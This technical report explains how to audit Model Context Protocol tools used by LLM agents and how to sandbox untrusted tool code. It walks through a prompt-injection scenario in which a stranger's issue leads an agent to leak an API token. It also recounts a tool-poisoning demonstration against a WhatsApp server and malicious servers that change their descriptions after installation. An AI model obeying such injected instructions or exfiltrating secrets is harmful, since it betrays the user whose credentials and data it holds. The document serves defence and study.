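# Auditing what LLM agents' tools do at runtime while limiting the authority of untrusted code

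## What authority does an agent's tool have, and why is its behaviour hard to audit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop inside a second program, which carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. The second program does this through tools, which are functions that read a file, fetch a web page, query a database or send a message. Developers install many of these tools as packages from third parties, and these packages often run with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the person who installed them. Auditing a tool means finding out what it does with that access, and confining it means limiting the access to what its task needs. Much of the difficulty comes from having to do both at once, because some of a program's behaviour shows only when it runs.

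### The agent loop

The host is the program that runs the model, such as a coding assistant in a text editor or a chat application. Before running the model, the host gathers a list of available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. It puts this list and the user's request into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next output. The model then produces either a reply for the user or a structured request to call a tool. The host, not the model, carries out the call, then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final reply or the host stops it, for instance after a timeout.

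*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that documents source code. One tool reads the code from a local folder, and another fetches web pages about a library the code uses. After several such calls, the model requests a final one that writes the documentation to disk. The model chooses each step based on what its context holds at the time, rather than following an order a programmer fixed in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), counts this flexibility among the main differences between agents and traditional software. This flexibility also means that any text entering the context can change what the agent does next.

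### The Model Context Protocol

At first, each host connected to tools in its own way, which led to incompatible and duplicated work. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced an open standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the official specification, divides the work among a host, its clients and a set of servers. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host creates one client for each server, which passes messages between the two. By design, a server receives only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host.

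The messages follow JSON-RPC, a plain-text format in which a request carries an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the reply repeats the identifier and adds a result. The two methods that matter most for an audit are `tools/list`, which a client sends to learn what tools a server offers, and `tools/call`, which it sends to use one of them. In the weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends the tool's name and a location, and the server returns a short text with the temperature and conditions.

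The current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake and sessions of earlier versions, so each request now stands alone and carries its own version number. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), also reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building clients and servers. A November post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), schedules the next version for 30 March 2027. Some auditing research still describes the older handshake, and test programs that depend on it need updating, but tools work through the same two methods as before.

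### What a tool is able to do

A server can be local or run remotely on another party's machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the usual local arrangement, in which the client starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages through the subprocess's standard input and output (stdio).

Launching a tool as a subprocess determines most of its authority, meaning everything it is able to do. The operating system ordinarily gives a subprocess the permissions of the user account that started it, so a tool that needs a single folder can open every file the user can open, start other programs and contact other machines. Bühler and colleagues found that MCP servers commonly run this way, with no isolation around the process. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to warn users that servers run with the client's privileges, and to launch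 servers in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what the code inside can reach. A host that ignores both recommendations can still use every server.

Environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts, are a partial exception. Developers often keep secrets in them. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server launched over stdio automatically inherits only a limited subset of these variables, which varies by platform. The user can pass it others, such as the key to an online service, through the host's configuration. A secret in a tool's environment is therefore often one that somebody meant the tool to have, but the restriction on inherited variables doesn't limit the tool's access to files.

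Authority over online accounts can matter as much as authority over the machine. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service. Once a user grants the server blanket permission to act on their behalf, its tools may read and write across private and public repositories, even though the task might concern only one.

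The standard remedy in security engineering is least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its task needs, but MCP does not impose this. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the current architecture page leaves enforcement to the host. How strictly a server is confined therefore depends on who wrote the host and how the user configured it.

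### When a result becomes an instruction

Tool results can contain text, images, audio, links, embedded files or structured data. A server that returns structured data should also supply it as text. Hosts should pass error messages from failed calls to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Every part of a response that the host may place in the context, including error messages, is model-visible output.

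The model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results in the same context. The host can label each part, but labels do not reliably stop the model from treating a sentence in a fetched web page as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the model will read. Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker writes to a web page or document and waits for the agent to retrieve it. They call a related attack tool poisoning, where the attacker puts instructions in a tool's name or description, or hostile code in the tool itself.

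*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the danger, slightly extended here, in which a developer uses a coding assistant with two tools. The repository tool is a local MCP server that reads project files and issues, which are bug reports and requests that strangers can post on a public project. Its environment contains an API token, a secret string that works like a password for the code-hosting service. The web-fetch tool retrieves pages from the internet. A stranger posts an issue that describes a plausible bug and adds an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to look up the tool's settings and include them in its answer for debugging.

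1. The developer asks the assistant to look into the new issue.
2. The model requests the issue, and the repository tool returns the full text, with the hostile instruction in it.
3. The model follows the instruction and calls the repository tool again, this time for its settings.
4. The tool reads the token from its environment and returns it with the rest.
5. The token is now in the model's context, and a later call to the web-fetch tool could carry it to an outside machine.

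Auditors describe such a sequence in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where outside data enters a tool. In this example, the sources are the environment variable, the project files, the issue text and the arguments of each call. A sink is a place where the arrival of certain data matters for security. Tan and colleagues treat model-visible output as the sink. The example shows why, since the hostile text can change what the agent does once it reaches that output, and a token that reaches it has leaked from the program that was supposed to keep it secret. Arrival alone does not prove a fault, because the repository tool exists to show issues to the model. An auditor still has to judge which data belonged in the response.

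The repository tool in this story is a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The tool reads the token on behalf of a stranger who cannot read it. The agent as a whole could also be called a confused deputy, since it holds the developer's permission to call both tools. The official security guidance for MCP uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in certain login procedures that lets an attacker obtain access without the user's consent. Tan and colleagues' broader sense fits auditing better because it covers any authority a tool holds.

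### Three ways for a tool to cause harm

In the running example, the tool's code does what its author intended, and the hostile content comes from outside. Tan and colleagues treat this as the main threat. The content may arrive in an issue, a project's README, a web page, a reply from an online service or an argument the model wrote. Kim and colleagues list real cases, including attacks that used prompt injection to reach private GitHub repositories. A benign tool isn't written to conceal what it does, so a tester who plants recognisable values in the sources it reads has a fair chance of seeing them leave the tool. The hard part is finding the calls and conditions that cause this.

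Careless developers cause a different problem. They mean no harm, but their tools do more than the descriptions suggest, or accept input that they should reject. The NSA guidance cites MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development, which let attackers run code remotely through crafted messages before version 0.14.1. Tan and colleagues ran one server whose descriptions gave no sign of network use, and their monitor recorded blocked attempts to contact an outside machine that provides browser support. They treat this as a possible gap in the description, or a miss by their own classifier, and not as proof of bad intent. An auditor can use a mismatch between description and behaviour to decide where to look, but not to determine motive.

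The third possibility is a malicious tool, or one that an attacker has taken over. Bühler and colleagues show a published example, a supposed Google Maps server whose description looks harmless but whose code replaces the mapping service's address with a different one. A malicious server can also act through other servers connected to the same client. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages through the trusted server. An audit of the WhatsApp server alone would have missed this danger, because it arose from connecting both servers to the same client.

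A clean test result is much weaker evidence when code is malicious, because the code can run harmlessly while it is being observed. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile server displayed a harmless description at installation and switched to a different one after its second use. Confining such code matters more than observing it, because confinement works whether or not the auditor has understood the tool.

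### What the traffic shows, and why someone has to run the tool

The obvious record to audit is the traffic between client and server. The specification recommends that clients log tool use, but the NSA found that many implementations keep minimal logs or none. The NSA asks for logs to include the exact parameters of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic fingerprint of each result.

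Even a complete log of this kind covers only the messages. In the running example, it would contain the request for the settings and the reply with the token, and an auditor who knew the token could search for it there and in later web-fetch calls. Suppose instead that the repository server is malicious, and that while answering an ordinary request for an issue it also sends the token straight to the server author's machine. The reply contains only the issue, so the log of that call could be identical to a benign server's. The messages don't show which files the tool opened, which programs it started or which machines it contacted unless the tool reports them.

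The log also does not record where each part of a result came from. A string in a response may come from an environment variable, a file or the call's arguments, and these sources have very different security implications. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any call and that the host display the arguments first, but this confirmation prompt shows the person the request, not what the program will do with it.

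Reading the tool's description and code reveals more and carries no risk. Tan and colleagues argue that it still misses behaviour that takes shape only at runtime, such as disguised file access or a secret that the program derives from a file. An auditor has to run the tool to see that behaviour, and a tool with the user's full authority can do damage during the test. Choosing calls carefully is not enough to prevent this, because a local server must already be running its code before it can answer even a `tools/list` request.

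Tight restrictions can also make a tool harder to audit. A tool without network access, credentials or realistic files may fail to start, or may never reach the code that the audit needs to observe. Tan and colleagues' SandScope runs tools on planted data and checks whether that data appears in their output, while Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound restricts each server to a list of permissions. Both have to give the tool enough authority for its behaviour to appear, but hostile code can use every permission they add.

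## What can an auditor learn without running the tool?

An auditor can read a tool's description, its input schema and, if the author has published it, its source code. A program can do this for thousands of tools with little effort. The auditor can then predict what a tool might do, but how far to trust those predictions depends on how much of the real program the text shows.

### Descriptions and schemas

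An auditor can get some first clues from a tool's name, description and schema, which the model also uses to choose tools. A parameter named `path` suggests that the caller can choose a file for the tool to access, and a description such as "search issues" implies that the response will contain text written by outsiders.

These clues concern what a tool can reach, not what it should reach. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-FSD, a system for finding tools that can read files outside their proper scope. It uses path-like parameters to pick candidates for testing, but it has to infer the permitted folders from other evidence, such as the folder in which the user launches the server. A general file reader and a tool that should stay inside one project could have the same schema.

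### Following a value through code

Source code shows how a tool produces its response. Static data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, traces this without executing anything. The analyser marks every value that comes from a source, follows the marks through the program, and raises an alert if one can arrive at a sink. Suppose the repository tool from the earlier example contains this function:

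```
def show_settings():
    token = os.environ["REPO_TOKEN"]
    settings = {"project": "demo", "token": token}
    return as_text(settings)
```

The first line of the body reads an environment variable, so the analyser marks `token`. The next line stores `token` inside `settings`, so the analyser marks `settings` too. The last line passes `settings` to another function, `as_text`. The analyser moves into `as_text`, marks its parameter, and checks whether the result depends on that parameter. If it does, a marked value reaches the tool's response, and the auditor has found a possible leak without having a token or starting the server.

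The path may include a sanitizer, which is code that makes the value harmless. For example, `as_text` would be a sanitizer if it replaced secrets with asterisks. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which uses taint analysis on MCP servers, raises an alert only if some path from source to sink has no sanitizer. The alert identifies a possible path, but the analysis can't determine whether anyone will call the function or whether the variable will hold a real secret when they do.

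### MCP-BiFlow

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) adapts this technique to MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its analyser, MCP-BiFlow, looks for unsafe flows in two directions. In a request-side flow, a value from the call's arguments reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file, querying a database or contacting another machine. In a return-side flow, outside content or sensitive internal data reaches the tool's response.

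In one MCP-BiFlow example, a tool called `fetch_html`, data flows in both directions. The web address in the call's arguments passes to the function that makes the network request, and the text of the fetched page is returned in the response. The code rejects addresses on private networks, but MCP-BiFlow keeps the mark on the address after this check because the caller still chooses where the request goes. It records the check and later assesses whether the check makes the flow safe.

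Before the analyser can trace anything, it has to find the code that handles each tool, which servers organise in many ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects by hand. In 54 of the Python projects, a direct declaration connected each tool to its function. Only 30 of the JavaScript and TypeScript projects worked this way, while 44 sent calls through a general handler that picks the code by the tool's name. An analyser that treats such a handler as a single function can attribute one tool's data to another.

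MCP-BiFlow therefore recognises 10 ways in which servers announce a tool to clients and 16 ways in which they direct a call to the tool's code, including name comparisons, lookup tables and function names that the program assembles from the tool's name. It matches announcements with call routes by tool name to produce an entry point for each tool. The entry point records the tool's name, the function that implements it, and the branch of the general handler that leads to that function. MCP-BiFlow starts tracing only from that branch.

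MCP-BiFlow traces flows from both ends. For request-side flows, let S be the set of argument values and K the set of sensitive operations. MCP-BiFlow computes F(S), everything that data from S can influence, and B(K), everything that can influence an operation in K. A candidate path must lie in the intersection, F(S) ∩ B(K), and connect S to K. For return-side flows, S is the outside content that the server reads and K is the tool's response.

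The analyser then drops paths with an effective safeguard, such as a strict list of allowed values. It applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses a language model for ambiguous questions, such as whether a caller still controls a value after validation.

Hou and colleagues gathered 32 confirmed vulnerabilities from public advisories and tested four other analysers on them. CodeQL lets users write queries about how data moves through code, and Semgrep matches code against rules. Snyk Code is a commercial analyser that recognises some MCP entry points. MCPScan was built for MCP and combines rules with a language model.

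| Analyser | Cases found, of 32 | Main reason for misses |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 | Default queries do not model MCP tools, their arguments or their responses |
| Semgrep | 8 | Loses flows that pass through helper functions or indirect routing |
| Snyk Code | 10 | Recognises only some ways of routing calls, and misses return-side flows |
| MCPScan | 11 | Does not recover whole paths in both directions; some cases lie outside its scope |
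| MCP-BiFlow | 30 | Loses track of some JavaScript parameters with default values and some callback functions |

The benchmark contains only vulnerable code, so it measures how many real problems each analyser finds but not how often it raises false alarms. Most of its cases are request-side, some of them mixed with returned content, because public advisories usually concern a concrete harmful operation. Finding 30 of 32 problems is therefore good evidence that MCP-BiFlow can follow arguments into dangerous operations, but weaker evidence that it can detect secrets or hostile text that reach the model and do no other damage.

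A larger run on 15,452 server repositories showed the same imbalance. MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of similar findings, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Of these paths, 111 led to code execution, five to database queries and two to network requests. In none of them was the harm limited to what the model read.

The reviewers rejected 216 groups in their first pass. In 122 of them, the user's input did not control the target of the request, and in 53 the target was fixed or came from configuration. The final review was stricter because it was meant to decide what to report to developers, so 118 out of 549 does not measure the analyser's precision.

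Finding the entry points made a large difference. In a separate set of reviewed findings, the full system found 424 that reviewers had confirmed, compared with 287 when entry-point recovery was switched off.

### Predicting flows from descriptions alone

Some servers publish no code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote address but neither a package nor a source repository. The paper's program, MCPSEC, uses tool names, descriptions and input schemas to predict where indirect prompt injection could enter.

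MCPSEC first asks a language model to guess where each tool gets its data and what it returns, including caches and services that the description doesn't mention. Conventional code assembles the guesses into paths and discards any that fail to connect an outside source to the tool's output. The model then rates each remaining path on four points:

- how intact the outside content is when it arrives
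- how easily an attacker could write to the source
- whether the output can express an instruction, which free text can and a fixed-format identifier can't
- whether the tool filters what it returns

For each path it considers dangerous, MCPSEC writes a short attack scenario for an analyst to check later.

Zhang and colleagues tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and it flagged 143. They chose open-source servers but withheld the code from MCPSEC, so that evaluators could compare its predictions with the real programs. After reading the code, the evaluators judged 105 of the 143 scenarios plausible, three partly plausible and 35 implausible. The implausible scenarios usually failed because the tool happened to reduce outside content to a count, an identifier or a status code, or reworked it so heavily that an instruction would not survive. Of the 143 tools, 132 did no deliberate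 filtering.

The evaluators also ran the flagged tools with harmless arguments. They recorded the outside data just after it entered each tool and compared it with what the tool returned. Of the 143 tools, 16 returned outside content word for word and 88 returned it in altered form, so 104 could carry such content to the model. Another 20 returned only metadata about the content, and 19 returned nothing from it.

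In this test, 96 of the 105 tools with plausible scenarios were reachable. That count includes tools that returned only metadata, so not all 96 could necessarily deliver an instruction. Of the 35 tools with implausible scenarios, 25 were reachable too. Flows from outside to the model are evidently common, and finding one does little to separate dangerous tools from harmless ones.

Reachability proves only that something derived from outside data appeared in the tool's output in one run with particular arguments. An attacker may still be unable to write to the source, an instruction placed there may not reach the output intact, and a model may not obey it. A negative result also applies only to the arguments used, since different ones might have let outside data reach the output.

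Zhang and colleagues examined attacker control and survival separately. They planted a harmless marker in sources they controlled and, once it came through, replaced it with a test instruction inside their own local copy of the server. They confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable by their definition, which doesn't require a model to follow the instruction, because whether it does depends on the model and the wording.

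MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those 95, but it had also flagged 81% of all the tools, which makes the result less impressive. A simpler agent using the same language model flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95, so MCPSEC flagged 45 more tools to catch 13 more of the 95. Nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong, since some of the 82 unconfirmed tools were impossible or unethical to test. At an average of $1.65 per server, MCPSEC looks most useful for deciding which tools to examine first.

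### From code patterns to deployment advice

An auditor who is about to install a server may only need to know whether its code can write files, start programs or use the network at all. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program built to check this. It searches Python code and tool metadata for the keywords and text patterns that its rule file lists for each capability. For example, a call to `subprocess.run` indicates that the server can execute commands, and opening a file in write mode indicates that it can change files. The program then combines the matches into a weighted risk score.

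Each capability leads to advice on deploying the server. For file access, the advice is to give the server only the directories it needs, preferably read-only. For command execution, the advice is to run the server with a Linux setting that stops a program from gaining extra privileges. The advice is generic, and the user has to turn it into a configuration. Bühler and colleagues' AgentBound goes further and can draft a permission list for each server.

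Pattern matching does not trace data through a program, so a match on `subprocess.run` does not show whether an outsider's text can reach the command. It also does not show whether the line ever runs. Code that performs the same operation indirectly may produce no match.

The optional dynamic check addresses part of this problem by running the server in a Docker container, which gives the program a restricted view of the machine. A fuzzer, a program that sends many test inputs, calls the server's tools with hostile arguments. A monitor records the resulting commands, file operations and network connections using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. The check therefore records what the server does instead of guessing from its text, and it works whatever language the server is written in. However, it requires a privileged container,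 which lacks much of the isolation a container normally provides.

Huang and colleagues tested the static part on MCPTox, a collection of tool-poisoning attacks built around 45 real servers, and it detected 367 of 491 samples (75%). They also report detecting 100% of the samples that contain explicit capability indicators, but this figure excludes samples in which the rules had nothing to match.

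They then tried both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part flagged both Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it cannot analyse. The dynamic part flagged all nine.

That result is hard to interpret because the test included no safe servers for comparison. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The monitor may have recorded behaviour that these servers share rather than their individual flaws. The experiment supports the claim that the dynamic check detects capabilities across languages, but it does not show whether the check can tell a vulnerable server from an ordinary one.

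### What static results leave out

Many of the facts that decide whether a flow is dangerous do not exist until someone deploys the tool. An auditor may see in the code that a server opens a file in a configured folder or contacts a configured address, but not which folder or address the user will choose. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested servers on the public internet, points out that static analysis also cannot show whether a deployed server enforces access control.

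The model also decides the order of tool calls at runtime, so one tool can leave behind a file that a second tool uses, even though nothing in the code links them. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCAN-MCP, an analyser that predicts such links within a server. In a sample of 100 servers, they confirmed 19 vulnerabilities that depended on a sequence of tools. Calling only the last tool in each sequence reproduced none of them.

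An auditor may also be unable to inspect all the code a tool relies on. If a local server mainly forwards requests to an online service, its source shows the request but not what the service does with it. Even when the server is fully local, analysers often don't look inside third-party libraries, and they can miss functions that a program selects or generates while it runs.

When an analyser cannot determine whether a path is possible, it can report the path and risk a false alarm or drop it and risk a miss. Zha and colleagues checked by hand which reports on the same 100 servers they could reproduce in an isolated machine. They reproduced 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep and 70 of 191 from AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent analyser that uses a language model. Some of Semgrep's false alarms concerned dangerous functions that outsiders could not reach, and AI-Infra-Guard reported ordinary error messages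 as leaks.

SCAN-MCP did better, with 124 of its 150 reports identifying real vulnerabilities. Without its filters, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real, so the filters removed 44 real vulnerabilities along with hundreds of false or unconfirmed reports.

The number of servers flagged by static analysis is a poor guide to how many are vulnerable. The static stage of Huang and colleagues' MCP-FSD flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers, and contained runs later confirmed 150 vulnerable instances. These figures do not give an error rate, because each instance is a combination of a tool and an access policy rather than a server, and only selected candidates were run.

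Descriptions fail differently, because they can be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description and 1,907 had one that did not match the code. At least one mismatch appeared in 775 servers (35%). In a hand-checked sample of 200 flagged tools, eight were false alarms, so the overall count is probably close.

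The most common mismatch was a description of features that the code lacked, which is more likely to waste an agent's time than to harm anyone. Other mismatches were serious, such as a tool described as only echoing a message that also returned a secret key from its environment. Another tool was described as a converter for local PDF files, but its code uploaded each file to an outside service. MCPSEC relies on descriptions being truthful, so it would have no basis for predicting that upload. An auditor could find it by reading the code, or by running the converter on a harmless file and watching where the data went.

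## How can untrusted tool code be run safely?

The PDF converter from the last example has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or contact another machine. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network. A sandbox puts a barrier between the program and the machine's kernel. The barrier's strength depends largely on how much of that kernel the program can still reach.

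In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) sorts sandboxes by where they place the barrier between a program and the rest of the machine. Some run the program on the machine's own kernel and restrict what it may request from that kernel. Virtual machines give the program a separate kernel, and WebAssembly runtimes put the barrier in the software that executes the program.

### Restricting an ordinary process

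The lightest sandboxes start the tool as a normal process and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. macOS has one built-in facility for this, Seatbelt, which checks each operation against a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, developers usually combine several components:

- Landlock limits which files and folders a process may use, and newer versions can also limit its network connections by port.
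- seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a process from opening network connections at all, but it can't distinguish one file path from another.
- Bubblewrap starts a program inside namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the files, running programs and network. Files outside that view do not exist as far as the program can tell.

With suitable rules, the kernel would let the converter open the one PDF the auditor chose, but block it from reading the user's passwords or uploading the document. These restrictions also apply to any program the converter starts.

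Most tools run unmodified and at nearly full speed in such a sandbox. They also remain visible in the machine's process list, so a monitor can record which files they open and which programs they start. But every permitted system call still runs code in the machine's kernel, and a hostile tool may be able to exploit a flaw in that code to escape the restrictions.

### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with the files it needs and uses namespaces to give it what looks like its own machine. It also limits the memory and processor time the program can use. Developers already distribute much server software in containers, so compatibility is good, but the program still shares the machine's kernel.

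Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five sandbox products with default settings on one Linux server. They ran 28 probes in each sandbox to see whether it revealed details of the real machine. In Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, 10 probes revealed such details, including the kernel version and disk serial numbers. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual system-call filter and several other protections, so its results are weaker evidence about a carefully configured container.

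gVisor, which Google develops, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. gVisor's documentation calls this component the Sentry. It runs as an ordinary application, intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in its own code, written in a language that prevents many memory errors. The Sentry makes a limited set of system calls to the machine's kernel when it needs something from it. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the purpose is to add a defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs.

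This exposes much less of the kernel. Docker's default filter lets a program make 361 kinds of system call unconditionally, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry's filter allows 84. An attacker would usually have to break the Sentry and then escape through one of those 84 calls.

The Sentry doesn't implement every Linux feature, so programs that depend on a missing one fail. Programs that make many system calls also slow down, because each call involves extra work.

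### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine gives the tool its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the tool's system calls. The guest kernel can access only simulated hardware, which a program called a virtual machine monitor provides with help from the processor. To escape, hostile code normally has to take over the guest kernel and then exploit a flaw in the monitor or the code that supports it. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated devices and kernel features removed, so it starts faster and has less code to attack.

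Amazon's Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, can make only 55 kinds of system call to the host's kernel. Pillar Security, a security vendor, reports that E2B's Firecracker microVMs start in about 150 milliseconds, compared with 90 for Daytona's containers. The difference would hardly matter in an audit that runs a tool for several seconds. Linux tools generally run unmodified in a microVM, but a tool that needs a macOS program or a database on the user's machine may not work.

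The stronger barriers mostly have better public vulnerability records. For the 24 months to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four flaws in runc, the program that starts most Docker containers, and all four could let code escape. gVisor had three flaws, none of them an escape. Firecracker had two with escape potential, but nobody had demonstrated a takeover of the machine through either. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 recorded vulnerabilities of all kinds in the same period, and containers expose far more of that kernel than gVisor or microVMs do.

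A low count of published vulnerabilities can also mean that nobody has looked for them. Libkrun, the monitor that Microsandbox uses, had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public programme of automated bug-hunting, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its safety as unmeasured. They also found that products can be slow to adopt fixes. Arrakis had kept the same version of its monitor for 471 days and E2B's self-hosted edition for 399, and both lacked patches for serious flaws.

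The separate kernel also hides activity from an auditor outside the microVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same data-analysis program 100 times in each product and counted the system calls they could trace from the host. They recorded about 908,000 for the container and 1.3 million for gVisor, but only 17,000 for Firecracker, because most of the calls stayed inside the guest. To see which files a tool opened in a microVM, an auditor has to run a monitor inside the guest, and hostile code that takes over the guest could tamper with the monitor's record.

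### WebAssembly and WASI

Developers can compile programs to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. A runtime executes the instructions and confines the program to its own block of memory. The program cannot make system calls directly and can use only the functions the runtime supplies. WASI, a standard set of such functions, covers files, clocks, environment variables and, in newer versions, networking. If the auditor gives the converter only one folder through WASI, the converter cannot name files outside that folder.

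A program run under WASI starts with no access to files or the network, so least privilege is the default. Every request it makes for outside resources passes through the runtime, which gives the auditor a convenient place to record activity. Tan and colleagues' SandScope uses WASI partly for this reason.

The main obstacle is that few MCP servers come in this format. Developers have to recompile their tools, and tools that start other programs or depend on components built for a particular processor may need substantial changes. The runtime is also an ordinary process on the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the runtime can expose everything that process can reach.

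| Mechanism | Main barrier | Still shared with the machine | Compatibility | What an auditor can record from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel rules for files, system calls or network | Whole kernel, apart from blocked calls | Most existing tools | Files, programs and connections |
| Container | Separate view of files, programs and network | Whole kernel, apart from blocked calls | Most Linux tools | Files, programs and connections |
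| gVisor | Substitute kernel running as an application | Kernel, through a small set of calls | Many Linux tools, with some gaps | The Sentry's system calls and network traffic |
| MicroVM | Separate kernel on simulated hardware | Monitor and the kernel features it uses | Most Linux tools | Network traffic and changes to shared files |
| WebAssembly with WASI | Runtime that supplies every outside function | Runtime and the kernel features it uses | Tools compiled for WebAssembly | Every request to the runtime |

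The first few rows aren't strictly ranked. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the policy and the attacker.

### Files, network and credentials

Even a perfect barrier protects only what stays outside it. If a user gives a microVM access to an entire home folder and an unrestricted network connection, a hostile tool inside it can copy out every document without escaping. The safety of every design therefore depends heavily on which files the tool can see, which machines it can contact, and whether it holds any real credentials.

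A user makes a folder available in a sandbox by mounting it, which means attaching it to the sandbox's file system. A read-only mount lets the tool read the files but not change them. A writable mount gives the tool more authority than it may seem to. Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, mounts the current project automatically, and Prasakis accepts that an agent inside could read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. An auditor can avoid this risk by mounting a copy or a folder of invented files.

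The usual way to control egress, the traffic leaving a sandbox, is to remove the sandbox's direct network connection and send all requests through a proxy, a program that forwards them. The proxy blocks requests to any destination that isn't on an allowlist, and it can log both allowed and blocked requests. Some proxies also check the type of request. An example policy in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) lets one program read from GitHub's API but not write to it. Even with an allowlist, a tool can still leak data to an approved destination.

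A proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. Take the repository tool from the running example, which needs an API token to fetch issues:

1. The user stores the real token on the machine, outside the sandbox. The tool receives a placeholder or nothing at all.
2. The tool sends its request for an issue to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the request is going to the code-hosting service.
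4. The proxy adds the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The service returns the issue, and the proxy passes it to the tool.

If a stranger's instruction now makes the tool reveal its settings, the response contains no usable token. Malicious code could also search the sandbox's memory and files without finding the secret. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes this arrangement in Docker's product for coding agents, and SideKernel uses it for the agent's own login. The one exception in SideKernel is when the user first logs in from inside the sandbox, which briefly puts the credentials there. SideKernel immediately copies them out and deletes them from the sandbox.

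The proxy prevents a hostile tool from stealing the token, but not from misusing its authority. The tool can still request a private repository through the proxy, which will attach the token if its rules permit the request, so the token still needs narrow permissions. Some tools also use a secret in their own calculations, for example to sign a message, and won't work unless the proxy can do those calculations for them.

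### How Anthropic confines three products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company made these choices for products built on its Claude models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praised the account and complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to judge how far to trust them. Anthropic is describing its own products, but it includes several failures.

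The first product, the chat service claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Each session has a temporary file system and no access to the user's machine. The main danger is therefore to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers. gVisor reduces this danger by limiting how much of the shared kernel each customer's code can reach. The drawback of this setup is that the agent can't work directly on a user's files.

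Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine because it needs the project and the developer's programs. Anthropic at first let it read files freely and asked the user to approve each write, command or network connection, reasoning that developers could understand the commands. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

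Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Commands may read files and write inside the project folder, but by default they have no network access. Most commands could now run without approval, so permission requests fell by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

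A process outside the sandbox still decides which commands run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox's protection.

The third product, Claude Cowork, does office work for people who may not be able to judge a system command. Anthropic therefore concluded that its safety could not depend on their approvals and chose a full virtual machine. Users select which folders to mount, and the computer's other files remain invisible to the virtual machine. Each folder can be mounted as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a temporary token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

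Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because a start-up failure had made the whole product unusable. The code the agent runs stayed inside, so Anthropic considers the effect on security small.

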